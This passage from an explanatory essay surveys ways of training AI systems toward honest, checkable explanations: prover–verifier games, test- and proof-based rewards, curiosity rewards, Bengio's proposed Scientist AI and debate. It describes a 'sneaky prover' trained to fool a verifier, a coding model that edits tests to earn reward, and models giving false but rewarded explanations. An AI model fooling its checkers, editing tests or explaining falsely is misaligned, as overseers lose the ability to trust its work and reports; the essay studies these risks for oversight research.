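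Over the training rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, though the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws. Solutions that were easy for the small verifier to check also tended to be easy for people to check. Training worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

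The main objection is the loss of accuracy, which researchers call the legibility tax. The prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, against 80% for the model rewarded only for right answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose to avoid this loss by training a solver to find the right answer and a translator to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their small experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained on something like the original game. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

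Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker standard than correctly saying what produced the answer. The translator may reach the solver's answer by a completely different route, and nothing in the training discourages that. The translator resembles the people in Mercier and Sperber's account who reach a conclusion first and then look for reasons that others will accept, except that here a verifier has learned to reject bad reasons. Kim and Lee also penalise the translator for being convincing when the solver is wrong, so it has less incentive to defend mistakes.

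### Tests and machine-checked proofs

A simpler remedy is to take the judge's opinion out of the reward, as developers already do with program tests and answer keys. A confident tone doesn't raise the reward when answers are checked against a key, and in Kenton's experiment the key produced the highest accuracy. But the training signal can still be wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a programming model that gets the reward by editing the tests instead of solving the problem.

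Rewards based on whether a program passes its tests do not depend on the model's explanation. Suppose a model fixes a program and says that the crash came from a missing file, when the real cause was a misspelt variable that it corrected along the way. The program passes every test, so the model earns full reward despite the false explanation. To penalise the explanation, someone would have to test it separately, by restoring the misspelling, supplying the file and checking whether the program still crashes.

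Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter than tests, because they confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. A model can't get a false theorem past a sound checker by writing well. But the checker doesn't check the English explanation of what the theorem means, which idea makes the proof work or how the model found it, and any of that could be wrong. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the person asking had in mind.

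Like the doctor's prediction about Susan's measles, a flawless proof may explain very little. A proof that works through thousands of cases can convince a mathematician that a theorem is true without showing why. Developers who want explanations of proofs therefore have to go back to rewarding what readers find illuminating, although these readers at least know that the theorem is true.

### Rewards for learning about the world

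The world can correct machines too, as it corrects people in the theories centred on prediction and control. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning system for improvements in its own predictions. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$r = E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}$$

where $E$ is the system's prediction error before and after it learns from an observation. Suppose a robot can watch a clock that it already predicts perfectly, a screen of random noise, or a latch that it is starting to understand. The clock offers no reward because there is no error left to reduce. The noise offers none either, because watching it longer doesn't make it more predictable. If the robot's error about the latch falls from 40% to 25%, it earns 0.15, so it keeps studying the latch. Had the reward been for surprise, the robot would have watched the noise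 for ever.

Rewarding a system for improving its predictions is the closest thing in machine learning to the drive that Gopnik describes, and the learning-progress hypothesis about human curiosity is the same idea. The reward doesn't depend on whether an audience likes what the system says, so the system has no incentive to flatter. But it also has no incentive to explain anything to anyone. And the system is rewarded for better predictions even when the theory behind them is false, as Ptolemy's was.

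Explanations can help machines learn about causes too. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world to pick the odd object out of a group. Some agents also had to predict a short explanation of why a choice was right or wrong, such as that the object had a unique colour. These agents learned tasks that the others mostly failed at. When two features always went together in training, the explanations determined which one the agents relied on later. In further tasks, agents trained with explanations became better at experimenting to find out which feature mattered.

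The results resemble experiments in which people learn more when they explain. But the simulation supplied the explanations, and they were always correct. If explanations can determine which feature an agent relies on, false ones could presumably lead it to rely on the wrong feature. The experiment therefore gives a reason to use true explanations in training, but it does not show how to get them.

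### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world from what it observes, instead of acting in it to imitate or please people, and would have no goals of its own. One part would come up with theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that assesses what other AI systems are about to do.

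For such a system, what people say would be one more thing to explain. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a timing belt snapped without any visible wear, and then reads the mechanic's statement that it went "without warning". It might estimate that a mechanic would say this 95% of the time if it were true, and 60% of the time if it were false, to avoid blame. The probability that the belt showed no wear then becomes

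$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.60 \times 0.5} \approx 0.61$$

A model trained to imitate mechanics would learn to reproduce the phrase "without warning", while one trained to please the garage's customers would generate whatever reassured them. The Scientist AI would treat the mechanic's statement as weak evidence, much as a vigilant listener would.

The hard part is getting an AI system's conclusions into words. If developers train the question-answering part on people's judgements of its answers, it could become a human simulator, which gives the answers a person would think correct. The system might then have excellent theories but give explanations that are merely convincing. Training that part only on observations would avoid human judgement, but many questions are about causes that nobody observes.

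The evidence may also fit several theories equally well. Attaching probabilities to the theories partly addresses this, because the system could report that two explanations remain possible instead of picking the one that sounds better. But those probabilities depend on how plausible the system rated each theory beforehand, and when data are scarce, they depend mostly on that initial rating. So far this is only a design, and it needs trials like those of debate before anyone can say how truthful its explanations would be.

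### Where checking runs out

Answer keys, program tests and proof checkers work only where claims can be checked. Prover–verifier games have the same limit during training, because both the verifier and the prover learn from problems with known answers. A verifier trained on school mathematics might still be useful on problems without an answer key, but Kirchner and colleagues left testing this for later work.

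Debate is meant to go further by breaking a claim that the judge can't check into smaller ones until the judge can check one of them. This works for claims about prime numbers, and also for a program if the critic can produce an input that makes it fail. It works less well for explaining why a marriage failed. One debater may blame money and the other an affair, and each can add supporting details that are just as hard to check. If the judge can only compare how well each story fits the known facts, hearing two opposing persuaders can leave the judge no wiser, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model predicts. Carro's human judges improved modestly on claims they couldn't look up, so debate can help even without a decisive check. Kenton and colleagues consider it an open question whether their result holds where there is no agreed right answer.

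Rewards for prediction need no judge, but they do need results, which one-off events such as wars rarely supply.
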